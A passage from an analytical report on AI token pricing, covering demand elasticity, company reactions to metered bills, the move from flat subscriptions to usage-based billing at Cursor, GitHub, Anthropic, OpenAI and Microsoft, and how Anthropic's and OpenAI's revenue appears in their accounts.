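| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models at their different prices | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-source model | just above 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of similar capability | about 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models whose own price changed | about 0.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 1.5) |
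| Zhang and colleagues | Implied by profit margins | about 1.4 to 1.9 |

Capability had a much larger effect than price. Halving the price would multiply a small model's share by about 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and by about 3.7 at an elasticity of 1.9. An advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplied the share by about 15. Customers also took time to react, as only about 12% of developers reconsidered their choice of model in any given week.

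Growth in total use is even harder to attribute to price. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year. Over the same period, OpenRouter also gained customers, models learned to do new kinds of work, and agents multiplied the tokens used per task. Attributing all the growth to price would ignore these other causes and give an elasticity of almost 3, which would mean that price cuts greatly increase spending. Zhang and colleagues' estimates cover how traffic is divided among models, so they cannot separate these causes from the effect of price.

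Demand for electricity, an older metered service, responds more to price in the long run than in the short run, probably because people need time to replace heaters and appliances. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026), which combines many earlier estimates, puts the elasticity at about 0.16 in the short run and 0.38 in the long run, and finds no clear trend over ninety years. Companies likewise need time to rebuild their work around cheaper AI, so an estimate taken a few weeks after a price cut could miss most of its effect. The long-run elasticity for tokens could be much higher than for electricity, because electricity is a mature product and people are still finding uses for AI.

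### How companies reacted to metered bills

American companies spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to a survey reported by the Atlanta Fed (2026). The 2026 figure is about $170 a month per employee, and it covers all AI investment, not just tokens. The best-known stories about AI bills are about companies that spent far more than this average, some of which had recently moved from flat per-seat prices to API prices.

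Uber's chief technology officer said that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Willison finds the story overblown, because coding agents became much more useful in November 2025 and a budget set that year could easily have been too small. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, later said on a podcast that it was hard to connect the growing share of code written with Claude Code to more useful features for customers, and that the spending was harder to justify without that connection. Headlines presented his remarks as a verdict on AI spending. The overrun is an executive's own account, but it is evidence that Uber forecast its spending badly, not that it cut its use.

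Microsoft did cut back, cancelling Claude Code licences before its financial year ended in June. A reporter at The Verge said the decision was partly financial. Microsoft also sells a competing tool and wanted its engineers to use it, so the cancellations are weak evidence about price. Willison sees both cases as signs of strong demand, because a well-chosen price should make customers uncomfortable but still get them to pay.

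The largest figure is also the least reliable, because it comes from a second-hand anecdote. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports an AI consultant's claim that a client, whom Axios did not name, accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic was then on course for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, so this customer would have supplied about an eighth of a month's revenue. The same sum would cover the usage of about 400,000 programmers like the one in the earlier example, who gives an agent 20 tasks a day. An automated system running out of control might spend that much.

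Some companies encouraged heavy use before they began to limit it. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, describes an entrepreneur who told employees to "spend their salary in tokens". Meta briefly ran a leaderboard of the biggest token users. Some people at companies with usage targets asked AI about the weather just to hit those targets. Salesforce later began to redesign its targets to measure results instead of AI use.

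These are anecdotes too, but the article also cites data from EntelligenceAI, a startup that studied more than 2,000 companies using AI coding tools. Only 18% of their token spending led to code that reached users. Some of the other 82% was still useful, since programmers also use agents for tests, internal tools and experiments that they later abandon. Noahpinion describes much of this experimentation as healthy and predicts that it will decline.

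In all these companies, the people using the agent did not pay for it. A metered contract charges the employer for every token, but the tokens are free to an employee without a personal budget, as they would be under a flat plan. Metered pricing therefore reduces low-value use only after the employer passes on the price or sets a limit. Until then, the provider earns API prices on work that perhaps nobody has judged to be worth the money.

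Other evidence of a pullback is mixed. Axios cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%, which suggests disappointment but doesn't show that they spent less. Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The Ramp data reported by SaaStr come closer to showing that companies cut back, because the heaviest spenders' bills peaked in July, but cheaper models could lower a bill without any reduction in use.

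### What a provider can predict

A provider can use its records to calculate what each flat-rate subscriber would owe under metered pricing, but it cannot tell from them how much subscribers would still use if they paid for each token. The elasticities in the table are little help, because they come from customers who already pay for every token. Subscribers within their plan's limits pay nothing for an extra token, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Odlyzko concluded that even tiny charges reduce use substantially, so introducing a small price may reduce use more than any later increase.

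A provider can make a rough estimate of how much of the lost use was worth supplying. Suppose that a subscriber's requests range evenly in value from nothing to well above the metered price. A price of $3 per unit removes every request worth less than $3. If each unit costs $1 to serve, a third of the lost requests were worth less than their cost and two thirds were worth more. In general,

share of lost use that was worth less than it cost = cost ÷ price

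Serving a token costs roughly a quarter to a half of the API list price, according to the estimates discussed earlier. On this simple assumption, charging list price would remove some waste, but at least half of the lost use would have been worth more than it cost to serve.

The true share of waste could be higher if subscribers run many jobs of almost no value, such as agents left running overnight with no clear purpose. The broadband results suggest that it may be. The share could also be lower, because a person on metered pricing may skip a question worth ten cents to avoid deciding whether to spend three cents on it. When computing capacity is short and another customer would have paid list price for it, metering removes only use that was worth less than the use that replaces it.

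A fixed budget is less selective than a price, because it stops whatever comes last. A company that spends its whole annual budget by April and then switches off its agents loses the most valuable work of May along with the least valuable. A limit also hides demand from the provider, since a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit on Thursday might have wanted a little more use or ten times as much. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) makes the same point about caps on the length of a model's reply. When a reply stops at the cap, the record does not show how long it would otherwise have been.

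The paper argues that past records are usually not enough to predict the effect of a price, because providers chose their old prices and plans with particular customers in mind. It recommends offering different plans to randomly chosen customers, within a safe range of prices, and comparing what they do. The provider must also record who saw each offer, so that it doesn't count customers whose screens failed to load as having rejected the offer.

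Such a trial needs to run for months. If customers reconsider their choice of model as slowly as Zhang and colleagues estimate, a little under half of the eventual switching would happen within four weeks of a price change, and almost 90% within sixteen. Changes in a company's total AI use could take longer.

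## Moving heavy users from flat plans to metered billing

Providers usually move heavy users to metered billing in stages, because they can't be sure how customers will react to it. They start by limiting use over a few hours. Later they add a weekly cap, a more expensive plan, and credits for use beyond the allowance. Finally, they charge a seat fee plus API prices for all use. The order varies. Anthropic, for example, launched its Max plan three months before it announced weekly limits.

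### What each step does for profit and goodwill

In the earlier example of a $20 plan with 100 subscribers, a million tokens cost the provider $2. The provider makes a profit of $1,500 a month on the 95 light and moderate users. The other five have doubled their use to 200 million tokens each, so the plan as a whole loses $400 a month.

A limit of 1 million tokens every five hours would barely affect most people who work office hours. But an agent that runs day and night can use the full allowance in all 144 five-hour periods in a month, so each heavy user can still consume 144 million tokens, which cost $288. Short limits spread demand over the day more than they reduce it, and they cause little resentment because nobody waits longer than five hours.

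Customers find it harder to plan around limits they can't see. In November 2026, Microsoft began limiting use of Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant, for people without a paid Copilot licence. The thresholds can change during the day and Microsoft doesn't publish them, according to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026). Administrators can't view or adjust them either.

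A weekly cap of 10 million tokens limits each heavy user to about 43 million a month and raises the plan's profit to $1,171. Few subscribers reach such a cap, but someone who reaches it on a Wednesday may lose access for days, which is a good reason to try a competitor.

A $100 plan with five times the limits lets heavy users go back to using 200 million tokens. They are happier, but each pays $100 and costs the provider $400, so its profit disappears. The provider does better than with the cap alone only if people on the larger plan average fewer than about 83 million tokens.

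With credits, people who reach the cap can pay to continue, though some get a bill they didn't expect. Suppose the provider charges $8 per million tokens, four times its cost. A heavy user who wants only 50 million tokens a month at that price buys about 7 million beyond the cap for $57. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced this option for business customers, letting employees who reached their seat's limit continue at API prices.

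Charging a $20 seat fee plus $8 per million tokens for all use earns the most, but it also raises bills for people who caused no problem. A moderate user with 8 million tokens a month would pay $84 instead of $20.

| Terms | Tokens per heavy user | Heavy user pays | Profit on all 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 plan, no limit | 200 million | $20 | −$400 |
| Five-hour limit | 144 million | $20 | $160 |
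| Five-hour limit and weekly cap | 43 million | $20 | $1,171 |
| $100 plan with five times the limits | 200 million | $100 | $0 |
| $20 plan, weekly cap, overage at $8 | 50 million | $77 | $1,386 |
| $20 seat, all use at $8 | 50 million | $420 | $4,700 |

The last row assumes that the 95 other users don't react, which is unlikely when their bills rise by 40% to 320%. Anthropic and OpenAI charge this way only in business plans and still sell flat plans to individuals.

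### Who changed what, and when

Most of the terms in the next table come from the companies themselves, including Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025), GitHub's April announcement (2026) and Anthropic's help pages. The old Claude Enterprise prices come from *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, by the research firm Forrester. The Codex dates come from an OpenAI notice that Willison quotes.

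| Date | Product | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor Pro, $20 | 500 requests a month | $20 of use at API prices |
| July 2025 (announced) | Claude subscriptions | Five-hour limits | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| November 2025 | Claude Enterprise | $40 or $200 per seat, with usage included | $10 or $20 per seat, plus API prices for all use; later a single $20 seat |
| April 2026 | OpenAI Codex | Credits per message | Credits per token, at API prices |
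| June 2026 | GitHub Copilot | Monthly "premium requests" | Monthly credits equal to the plan's price, spent at API prices |
| June 2026 (paused) | Claude, use by scripts and outside tools | Counts toward plan limits | Separate monthly credit at API prices |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Up to half the weekly limit on paid subscriptions | Same share on Max and premium seats; usage credits on Pro and standard seats |
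| January–March 2027 (planned) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | Customers set up metering if they want it | Metering on by default for new sales through resellers |

Sources give different dates for the Claude Enterprise change. According to Willison, an Anthropic spokesperson dated it to November 2025, but trade publications didn't cover it until April 2026, and Forrester puts the announcement in May. The dates probably differ because existing customers moved to the new terms only when they renewed their contracts.

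### From counting requests to counting tokens

Cursor, a code editor that resells models from several companies, used to measure use by the number of requests. Agents made this expensive because the hardest requests began to cost Cursor about ten times as much as simple ones. From 16 June 2025, its $20 plan instead included $20 of use at API prices.

Cursor estimated that a typical subscriber could make about 225 requests a month to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 under its new plan, at roughly 9 cents each. The old plan allowed 250, because each Sonnet request counted as two, so the typical Sonnet user lost only a tenth of their requests. But a programmer whose requests used ten times as many tokens as the median could have made 250 of them under the old plan, worth about $220, and could make only about 22 under the new one.

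Cursor handled the announcement badly. It advertised "unlimited usage" that applied only to Auto, a mode in which Cursor chooses the model, and called the $20 balance a rate limit. It rewrote the announcement on 30 June, apologized on 4 July and offered refunds for unexpected charges. On Cursor's forum, an annual subscriber complained in *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing* that the old plan had also included unlimited slow requests after the first 500. Cursor also added a $200 plan called Ultra, with 20 times the usage of Pro, according to Willison's *Cursor* (2025).

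OpenAI made a similar change to Codex on 2 April 2026 and extended it to existing Enterprise customers on 23 April. A credit is worth 4 cents, based on OpenAI's credit rates and API prices. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the single chat question in the first section would use 0.7 credits as a Codex request. The 50-step agent task would use about 70 credits, or $2.78, with no charge for storing text in the cache. OpenAI's old rate card, which a few Enterprise customers still use, gives an average of about nine credits per message for the same model. Token billing therefore costs less for companies that mostly send short requests and more for those that run long agent tasks.

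Credits also make the price harder to see. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Purchased 1000 credits, gone in under an hour* (2026), a customer complained that OpenAI didn't publish how much use a subscription included, sold credits only in large amounts, and kept any that customers left unused. At 4 cents each, 1,000 credits are worth $40, which a few agents working at the same time can easily spend in an hour.

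GitHub announced its change on 27 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. Under the old terms, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost users the same amount, and GitHub said it had absorbed much of the difference. The $10 Copilot Pro plan now includes $10 of credits, and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $39. Requests use up these credits at the model's API price, which replaces the fixed price per extra request that TSE described. Code completions, the short suggestions that appear as a programmer types, are still free.

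The subscription is now a prepayment for tokens, with no discount. GitHub also stopped letting subscribers fall back to a cheaper model when their allowance runs out. People on annual plans keep the old request-based system until their plan expires, but GitHub raised the number of requests that using a model consumes.

GitHub made several concessions to businesses. In June, July and August, it gave existing Business customers $30 of credits per user instead of $19. It also let them pool credits across the company. Suppose ten employees have $19 each, nine use $5 each and one uses $100. Without pooling, the company would pay $81 of overage. With pooling, total use is $145 and the allowance is $190, so the company pays nothing extra. Pooling leaves GitHub with less unused allowance to offset heavy use, but it removes an obvious reason for customers to complain.

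### Seats plus API prices

Anthropic's Enterprise customers lost more of their flat pricing. According to Forrester, the old terms charged $40 a month for a Standard seat and $200 for a Premium seat, with typical discounts of 10% to 15% on API prices. The new terms removed those discounts and charged $10 for a business user's seat and $20 for a programmer's, with usage billed separately. An employer who replaced a Premium seat with a $20 seat would save money only if the employee used less than $180 a month at API prices. The heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spend about $1,500, so the bill for one of them would be about $1,520. However, the old seat had usage limits, so that person might not have been able to do as much work for $200.

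*Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reports that customers also had to commit to a monthly amount, which Anthropic set from its own estimate of their token use. A company that commits to $50,000 but uses only $35,000 worth of tokens pays 43% more per token than the list price.

Anthropic has since moved new customers to a single $20 seat, and its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes two versions. Companies that sign up online buy credits in advance, and one heavy user can use up the shared balance and stop work for everyone until someone buys more. Companies that buy through the sales team receive a monthly invoice, so one person's heavy use raises the bill without interrupting anyone else. Both can set spending limits for each person and for the whole company.

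Microsoft has been more cautious with smaller businesses. Copilot Business licences cost $18 to $32 per user per month, and agent products such as Copilot Cowork cost extra based on use. Customers previously had to set up a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to pay for that use. Under the new policy, Microsoft will create the Azure subscription automatically with each new licence sold through a reseller. The default limit is 4,000 credits, or about $40, per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). Resellers can set it to zero to turn metering off.

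A company with 100 users could therefore owe up to $4,000 a month on top of $1,800 to $3,200 in licence fees, even if nobody had decided to turn metering on. Microsoft first planned to make the change on 2 November 2026, then on 1 December. Millward's *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (2026) reports that on 4 November Microsoft postponed it again, to between January and March 2027, and said it was responding to feedback from resellers. Microsoft's *December update* (2026) gives the same window.

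### Outside tools on flat subscriptions

Heavy users could also connect a flat plan to other software and use it in ways its pricing didn't assume. Claude subscribers, for example, could sign in to an outside tool with their Claude account, and the tool's requests counted toward the plan's limits. A tool that runs an agent all night uses allowance that most people would leave unused. Some outside tools may also miss the cache more often, which makes the same work cost more, and the provider can't fix someone else's software.

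After blocking OpenClaw in April 2026, Anthropic announced a broader rule on 13 May for programmatic use, meaning requests sent by scripts and other software instead of typed by a person. From 15 June, these requests would no longer count toward the plan's limits and would instead draw on a separate monthly credit at API prices. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) lists credits of $20 for Pro, $100 and $200 for the two sizes of Max, and $20 or $100 for a Team seat. The rule would also cover Anthropic's own Claude Code if a subscriber ran it inside another company's editor, as the editor maker Zed warned its users.

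People who only used Claude interactively would have lost nothing and gained a credit. But for someone who used all of a $200 plan through outside tools, the plan would have covered $200 of use a month, down from as much as $8,000 by SemiAnalysis's estimate. An Anthropic employee told subscribers that they wouldn't pay extra, a claim The Decoder called "only half the story".

Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), programmatic use still draws on the plan's limits. The notice doesn't explain the pause.

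In October 2026 Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans without changing the plans' usage limits. The credits work only with an API key, so subscribers can try metered billing without giving up anything. The credits don't stop an agent from running all night on the plan itself, and the weekly limit is still the main protection against that.

### Why rivalry slows the change

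Anthropic also struggled to move Fable 5 out of its flat plans. It put off the change several times, according to Tech2. It then kept the model in Max and the premium Team seats, which Willison attributes mostly to competition from OpenAI. Only Pro subscribers and standard seats moved to usage credits, starting on 20 July.

Those customers received a one-time credit of $100, enough to run the 50-step task about 14 times on Fable 5 at $6.95 each. Weekly limits, which Anthropic had raised temporarily, fell by a third on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Fable's share of the limit stayed at half, so subscribers who kept Fable could use a third less of it.

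The extensions also had a drawback. Willison wrote that many people had been losing sleep to make the most of Fable before it disappeared. An announced cut-off encourages people to use more just before it, but a provider short of capacity wants them to use less.

Both companies have used free credits, lower prices and higher limits to win customers or make a change easier to accept. When Anthropic began selling bundles of extra usage in April 2026, it offered each subscriber a one-time credit equal to the price of their plan. According to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, subscribers had to switch on extra usage to get the credit, so claiming it also turned on overage billing. In May, after a deal with SpaceX for computing capacity, Anthropic raised the usage limits for Claude Code and its API.

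When OpenAI introduced Codex-only seats, which have no monthly fee and no rate limits, it cut the annual price of a ChatGPT Business seat from $25 to $20 a month, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI brings usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans* (2026). Vaughan's *Codex Pay-As-You-Go Pricing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered companies $100 in credits for each new employee who started using Codex on a Codex-only seat, up to $500. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, so each $100 credit would last two to four weeks. A week after changing how Codex used credits, OpenAI launched the $100 ChatGPT Pro plan, which gave individuals more use at a flat price (Vaughan, *The Complete Codex CLI Pricing Guide*, 2026).

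Competition is strongest for individual subscribers because they pay by the month and can switch easily. If only one company meters its best model, its heavy users can move to the other company's flat plan. Users who cost a company more than they pay may still bring in business, because a programmer who is used to a tool may ask an employer to buy it, and employers pay API prices. Each company therefore has a reason to keep some unprofitable subscribers for as long as its rival does. Neither has published how many of these subscribers lead to business contracts, so it is hard to know whether keeping them is worth the expense.

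Businesses have fewer ways to avoid metered billing. Willison points out that they tend to sign year-long contracts, and that by late April 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI charged them API prices for coding agents. A company that objected to Anthropic's terms would have found similar ones at OpenAI. This may be why metered billing spread quickly in Enterprise contracts but stalled in consumer plans.

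Temporary offers are an easy way for providers to compete while keeping metered billing. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it let Pro subscribers use Fable within their plans for one week, after which they again had to pay with credits, according to claudefa.st (2026). OpenAI's faster modes have promotional rates with published end dates.

### What customers object to

Forrester's clients reacted badly to Anthropic's Enterprise terms. They argued that tighter limits and metering had removed much of what made Claude Code attractive to programmers. Many said Anthropic hadn't explained clearly what was changing or why. Some thought Anthropic had presented the change as a benefit even though heavy users would pay far more.

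Forrester agrees that costs now depend mainly on consumption, and warns that a few heavy users can turn successful AI adoption into a budgeting problem. Its article describes the separate credit for programmatic use as if it were in force, but Anthropic paused it, so customers faced fewer changes than Forrester lists.

The main reason providers give for metering is that, with agents, the number of seats or requests no longer tracks the cost of serving them. Cursor and GitHub have a strong case because they resell other companies' models and pay more when a request runs longer. GitHub also said that metering would let it loosen limits on heavy users. Anthropic has cited capacity as a reason for some of its restrictions on subscribers.

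Forrester is more sceptical, comparing flat seats to a free first sample that providers offered to attract technical users before charging for consumption. Both explanations can be true. OpenAI set its $20 price in 2023, before agents were widely used, so it probably didn't plan that price for today's use. But by 2025 companies knew that heavy users cost more than they paid, and kept selling flat plans to gain customers.

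Metering can also suit companies whose employees rarely use AI. Chris Miller, of the Microsoft reseller ATB Technologies, told Millward that 80% of a client's users could be wasting their licences. Such a client could save money by paying only for what its employees use, although Miller's firm earns money from helping clients manage metered bills.

Forrester advises customers to focus on the usage forecast instead of the seat price. It suggests asking how the provider arrived at the forecast, measuring the commitment over a year so that quiet months can offset busy ones, and agreeing on overage prices in advance. The forecast matters most for companies just beginning to use agents, because they have no history to check it against.

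### Signs that a transition is failing

A company that has to explain its new prices again within weeks, as Cursor did, has probably confused customers. Refund requests are a better measure of that confusion than complaints, because they come from customers surprised by a real bill. A provider can learn more by showing customers, before the change, what they would owe under the new prices. GitHub did this with a preview bill from early May. If many customers' preview bills are several times their current ones, the provider can expect trouble when metered billing starts.

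A single delay may give customers useful time to prepare, but repeated delays give them less reason to believe the next date. Microsoft has postponed default metering twice, and Anthropic kept extending the deadline for Fable. If Microsoft's resellers respond by setting the spending limit to zero for most of their clients, default metering will have little practical effect.

Metering is supposed to let a provider serve heavy users without rationing them. If a provider still has to turn customers away after introducing metering, it may have a capacity problem that the new prices haven't solved. Sign-ups for GitHub's individual plans were still closed when its credits took effect on 1 June (GitHub, 2026). GitHub had said its earlier restrictions were meant to protect reliability and performance, and that it would reopen sign-ups within weeks. A long closure would have been a stronger sign of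 a capacity problem.

Promotional credits can hide customers' negative reaction to metered billing. A GitHub Business customer whose employees each used $30 of credits a month paid no overage in August 2026. The same use in September would add an overage of $11 per employee, because the allowance fell back to $19. The provider needs to compare use before the billing change with use after the promotion ends, and to look at heavy users separately.

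Spending limits can also keep a company's bill low while preventing its most active employees from using the tool. Anthropic gives Enterprise administrators a count of "member-days lost", the days on which people couldn't use Claude because they had reached a limit. If a company with 200 users loses 60 member-days in a 30-day month, that is only 1% of the 6,000 available. But if all 60 fall on the 20 heaviest users, those people lose a tenth of their time with the tool. Anthropic's chart shows the top 10% of users by spending separately, so an administrator can spot this and raise their limits before those users look for another tool.

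## Reading the results in company accounts

Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from its own announcements and press reports of what it told investors.

### When a payment becomes revenue

A company records revenue when it delivers a service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a subscriber pays $240 on 1 October for a year of an AI assistant, the company records $20 a month, and its accounts for the year to December show $60 of revenue. The other $180 is deferred revenue, a liability, because the company still owes the customer nine months of service. The subscriber's usage affects the company's costs but not its revenue or deferred revenue.

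Providers record metered revenue when customers use the service. A business that uses $30,000 of tokens in November adds $30,000 to the provider's November revenue, even if it pays the invoice in January. If a customer buys $1,000 of credits and uses $300 by the end of the quarter, the provider records $300 as revenue. The remaining $700 is deferred revenue until the customer uses the credits or they expire.

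Providers also record committed spend as revenue gradually. If a customer commits to spending $1.2 million over a year and has used $200,000 so far, the provider has recorded $200,000 of revenue. It reports the other $1 million separately under "remaining performance obligations", which is revenue under contract but not yet earned.

Sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google make Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts harder to compare. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents. Accounting rules can support either method. A profit of 10 cents on that sale would be a 10% margin for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI, so Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger and its margins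 smaller.

### Run-rate revenue

AI companies often announce their run-rate revenue, which scales up recent revenue to a full year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, calls it an informal measurement and notes that the revenue scaled up can come from a quarter, a month or even one day.

For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the run rate can be about twice the revenue in the accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026. Its recorded revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to the company profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Anthropic recorded $35.3 billion in the 12 months to the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, and Sacra estimates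 that the run rate reached $80 billion a month later.

Anthropic's stated run rate fits its accounts reasonably well. The company put it at $47 billion in May, as AllMind notes, and four times its second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion.

OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of metered use based on recent data. The projection is riskier because it can count one-time spending as recurring. For example, if a customer spends $2 million in September on having agents rewrite its old software, that could add $24 million to the run rate.

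OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, but four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion. Rapid growth explains most of the gap. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. If it grew at a steady monthly rate, September brought in about $3.8 billion, an annual rate of $45 billion, and the rate on the last day of the month would have been higher.

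*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $70 billion a month before the $50 billion one. The earlier figure is harder to explain, because a run rate of $70 billion would have required monthly revenue of $5.8 billion, about 50% more than the September estimate. It was probably either a forecast or the result of a looser method.

Recorded revenue has the opposite weakness, because it can keep rising after sales have stopped growing. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If it stays there through December, OpenAI will record about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though its sales will not have grown since September.

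### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

The figures in the table come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*; Sacra; and Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Most of the first-quarter figures are the difference between two reported totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit | Adjusted operating margin |
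|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $2.08 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% in the third quarter was a sharp slowdown from the unusually fast first half of 2026, but it was close to the 48% growth in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

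In the newsletter article *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames most of the slowdown on the models. He says users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. Metered revenue quickly reflects such changes in taste, because a developer can send the next request to a different company. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, so the company has to win much of its business again with each release.

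According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from metered use (79% of its revenue) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%) in the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts metered revenue for the first half at $13.1 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $13.2 billion of metered revenue and $3.8 billion of subscription revenue for the third quarter.

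The share of revenue from subscriptions rose from about 20% in the first half to 22% in the third quarter, so revenue from flat plans grew somewhat faster than revenue from metered use. One likely reason is that a cut in token prices immediately lowers what metered customers pay, while subscription prices stay the same.

### Large customers and retention

On 30 September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million. A year earlier, 950 customers had reached the $100,000 level, according to Tully.

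According to Sacra, these customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The larger customers are therefore only 0.03% of the total, so revenue is far more concentrated than in YipitData's sample, where the top 1% brought in 46%. The difference may arise because the sample misses many of the largest contracts.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the nine months, though none accounted for more than 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

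Net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much as a group, counting those who left as zero. For business software sold by the seat, 120% is usually considered very good. A seat-based customer can spend more only by adding employees or upgrading, but a metered customer spends more whenever its staff give the agent more work.

If the measure applies to quarterly revenue, customers who spent $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 spent about $12.4 billion a year later, and newer customers spent the remaining $4.5 billion. Most of Anthropic's growth would then have come from customers it already had.

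The figure is a poor guide to the next year, because it starts from a time when many customers had only begun to try coding agents. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be 4.6 times as large after a year. Retention would then be at most 460%, even if all of that revenue came from existing customers.

### Margins

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributes this mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

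Adjusted operating margin leaves out the donation charge and employees' pay in shares. Leaving out the donations makes sense for judging Anthropic's prices, but pay in shares is a regular cost of employing the people who build the product, so leaving it out makes the result look better than it is. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative about prices, because about $21.9 billion of it is an accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable.

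Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about 88 cents a year earlier. Serving a token may therefore cost much less than the 25% of list price that outside estimates assumed. At 15%, Willison's month of heavy use would have cost Anthropic and OpenAI about $327 in total if OpenAI's costs were similar, still more than the $200 he paid.

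Anthropic uses the same kinds of chips for customers and for research, so the 15 cents depends on how it divides the cost of those chips between the two. The figure may also leave out the cost of free users and the share that cloud companies keep. Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on research computing in the same half at $9.7 billion, but Sacra's figures imply that all of its computing cost $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

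If $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers, almost three quarters went to research. Revenue per dollar of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether token prices cover the cost of serving customers. It fell in the third quarter partly because Anthropic paid more for computing, and it would also fall if the company trained a larger model.

### OpenAI's subscribers and revenue

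OpenAI's business began with consumers. In February 2026, it had 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. By early December, it had more than 100 million paying users, and its weekly users had grown from 900 million to about 1.2 billion.

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the 100 million total includes business plans, while February's 50 million did not. Adding the 9 million business users to February's count gives 59 million, so the comparable increase is about 70%, rather than the doubling that headlines described. OpenAI has not published how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses.

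The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. According to 孙 (2026), *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue had grown by 20%, leaving each at about half of the total. Consumer revenue therefore rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion and business revenue from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, so about three quarters of the growth came from businesses.

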